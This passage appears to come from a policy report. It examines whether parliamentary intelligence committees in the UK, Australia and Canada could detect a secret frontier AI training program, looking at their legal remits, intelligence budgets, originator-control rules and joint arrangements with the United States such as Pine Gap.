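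Australia's Intelligence Services Act bars the parliamentary intelligence committee from reviewing operations, sources, methods or the agencies' intelligence priorities. The committee also may not review information from a foreign government that refuses consent, or any activity that doesn't affect an Australian person. An agency could argue that training a model entirely on foreigners' messages falls under the last exclusion. A minister can also issue a certificate that stops a witness from giving evidence. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to bring all ten of the country's intelligence agencies under the committee.

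The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees operations and has strong powers to demand documents. The inspector-general could find a secret AI program and report it to ministers without any other member of Parliament learning of it.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, created by a 2017 act, has up to 11 members from both houses. The cabinet formally appoints them on the prime minister's recommendation. By law, the committee isn't a committee of Parliament. It reports to the prime minister, who can have passages removed from its reports before Parliament sees them.

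Its remit is nonetheless the widest of the three. It can review the national security or intelligence activities of any department, so officials couldn't put an AI program outside its remit by moving it to an unusual ministry. A minister can block the review of an ongoing operation if it would harm national security, but must give reasons and tell the committee when the review can go ahead. Ministers can also withhold especially secret operational information if they give reasons, and the committee has no right to cabinet secrets.

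| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Prime minister nominates, each house appoints | Government leaders nominate, each house appoints | Cabinet appoints on the prime minister's recommendation |
| Operations | Mostly finished ones | None | Yes, unless a minister blocks review of an ongoing one |
| Budgets | Each agency's | Each agency's | Can review finances in any department |
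| Foreign secrets | A minister may withhold them | Outside the committee's functions without consent | A minister may withhold some of them |

None of these bodies approves an agency's money, so none can stop a program the way an American appropriations committee can.

### Whether small budgets make up for it

An ally's legislators might need less access to notice a frontier program if it would stand out more in the budget. The committee put the British agencies' combined budget at £4.49 billion in 2022/23, or about $5.8 billion at $1.30 to the pound. In *Spending Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury promised them a real-terms rise of £600 million, about what it would cost to rent 100 megawatts of servers for 100 days.

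Only rough totals are possible for the other two countries. A 2017 government review put the Australian agencies' budget at nearly A$2 billion a year, and an expansion of the signals intelligence agency, announced in 2022, added an average of about A$1 billion a year. Canada's two main agencies together spend about C$2 billion a year.

| Country | Intelligence budget, in US dollars | 1 GW for a year, at cost | 100 megawatts for 100 days, rented |
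|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $132 billion | 7% | 0.4 to 0.9% |
| United Kingdom | $5.8 billion | 155% | 10 to 20% |
| Australia | about $2 billion | 450% | 30 to 60% |
| Canada | about $1.4 billion | 640% | 40 to 80% |

The American figure includes military intelligence and the British one leaves out most of it, but a fairer comparison would not change the conclusion. An American agency could hide the cost of the short run among its other spending. In Canada the run would cost at least two-fifths of the budgets of both main agencies, and even an understaffed committee ought to notice that.

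A dedicated building would also stand out, because none of the three allies is known to have finished a gigawatt AI site. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025 as Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. A secret 100-megawatt hall would draw about 20 times as much. A program will become easier to hide as companies build large campuses in these countries, because an agency could rent space in one.

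British governments have hidden spending on large weapons programs from Parliament. After the Second World War, Clement Attlee's government spent nearly £100 million on an atomic bomb without telling Parliament what the money was for. In the 1970s, governments of both parties spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret upgrade to the warheads on Britain's nuclear missiles, and Parliament learned of it only in January 1980. Both programs were large for a country of Britain's size. The money came from military and supply budgets, which are far bigger than the intelligence budget.

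A ministry could do the same today. The short run would cost at most 1.5% of the Ministry of Defence's annual spending of about £60 billion. Within the ministry, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees only the intelligence arm. The National Audit Office can help Parliament, since it has regular access to secret material for its own work and audits the accounts of both the ministry and the agencies.

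A small budget makes it hard for an intelligence agency to secretly build its own frontier model, but it does little to stop a defense ministry from secretly renting one, and nothing to stop a program that someone else pays for.

### An American project on allied soil

If the United States wanted a secret gigawatt site and couldn't get enough electricity at home, it might choose Canada for its hydroelectric power or Australia for its empty land. Washington would buy the computers, and the host would supply the land, the guards and a few dozen engineers. The $44 billion would never appear in the host's budget.

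The host's legislators would then run into *originator control*, a rule that bars a government from passing on or publishing another government's secret without the supplier's consent. The rule makes sense because few states would share intelligence if a partner's politicians could release it. The British committee's 2023 report on partnerships found that almost every part of intelligence work relies on or benefits from cooperation with other countries. The committee had also accepted the rule for the courts, and a 2012 House of Lords document lists foreign intelligence given "on a promise of confidentiality" as one of two narrow categories that the committee wanted to protect there.

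Under this rule, a committee could ask for a data center's lease, power contract and number of local staff, because that information belongs to the host country. The model, its training data and its test results would be American information, so a British minister could lawfully withhold them, and the Australian committee could not examine them at all without American consent.

Originator control has already had this effect at Pine Gap, a base near Alice Springs that controls American spy satellites and receives the signals they collect. Australia and the United States agreed to build it in 1966 and described it as a space research facility. In 1988 Prime Minister Bob Hawke told Parliament that its function was to collect intelligence. In 1999 the Australian Parliament's treaties committee reviewed an extension of the agreement and complained that the Defence Department would tell it little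 that wasn't already public. The committee noted that members of the US Congress could visit the base and get classified briefings on it.

A secret AI site in the Northern Territory would probably produce the same imbalance. American notice rules apply to an American program wherever its machines are, so a few members of Congress should know the program's purpose before it starts, but no Australian legislator would have to be told.

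The Australian government would know more than Parliament. The government's policy is that joint facilities operate with its "full knowledge and concurrence". A defense minister explained in 2013 that concurrence means approving a capability's presence in Australia, but not every task it performs. On that reading, Australia could agree to host a large computer and never be asked about a particular training run.

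The supplying state can also pressure a host that wants to disclose information. In the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had imprisoned at Guantánamo Bay, English judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarizing what American officials had told MI5 about his treatment. American officials warned that publication could harm intelligence sharing, and the High Court at first withheld the paragraphs. The Court of Appeal released them in February 2010, after an American court had made similar findings public. Parliament then restricted courts' power to order such disclosures in the same 2013 act that governs the committee.

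### An ally on American machines

In the reverse arrangement, which needs no new site, a British agency could rent classified computing from an American company, load its own intercepted messages and adapt an American model to them. This might begin with a contract like Google's £400 million deal with the Ministry of Defence, which covers ordinary hosting and data services. That sum is too small for much frontier work. Even at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, it would pay for 100 megawatts for only about 90 days. But once the contract, clearances and secure connections are in place, a training run can be added as a further order. Australia took the same route in 2024, when it announced a top-secret cloud from Amazon costing at least A$2 billion and kept the locations of the three data centers secret.

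In a joint US-British program, each government owns part of the secret. British officials could tell their committee that the model's abilities are American information, and American officials could tell theirs that the messages are British. The American officials would have the weaker excuse, since classification alone doesn't entitle them to refuse the intelligence committees. The British committee met its counterparts from the US Congress during 2023–25, but neither side is free to disclose the other government's secrets.

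If an ally relies on American suppliers, people in Washington may also know more about its program than its own legislators do. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even on servers abroad. In *Digital Service Providers*, a written answer, Ian Murray (2026) said the UK technology department had made no central assessment of what that law means for British government data. Washington could also cut off an ally in the middle of a run, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

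The British committee can ask a minister whether anyone has requested Washington's consent, because the protection for foreign information applies only if the other government refuses. If Washington refuses, the minister can keep the contents secret, but the committee will know that an American secret is involved.
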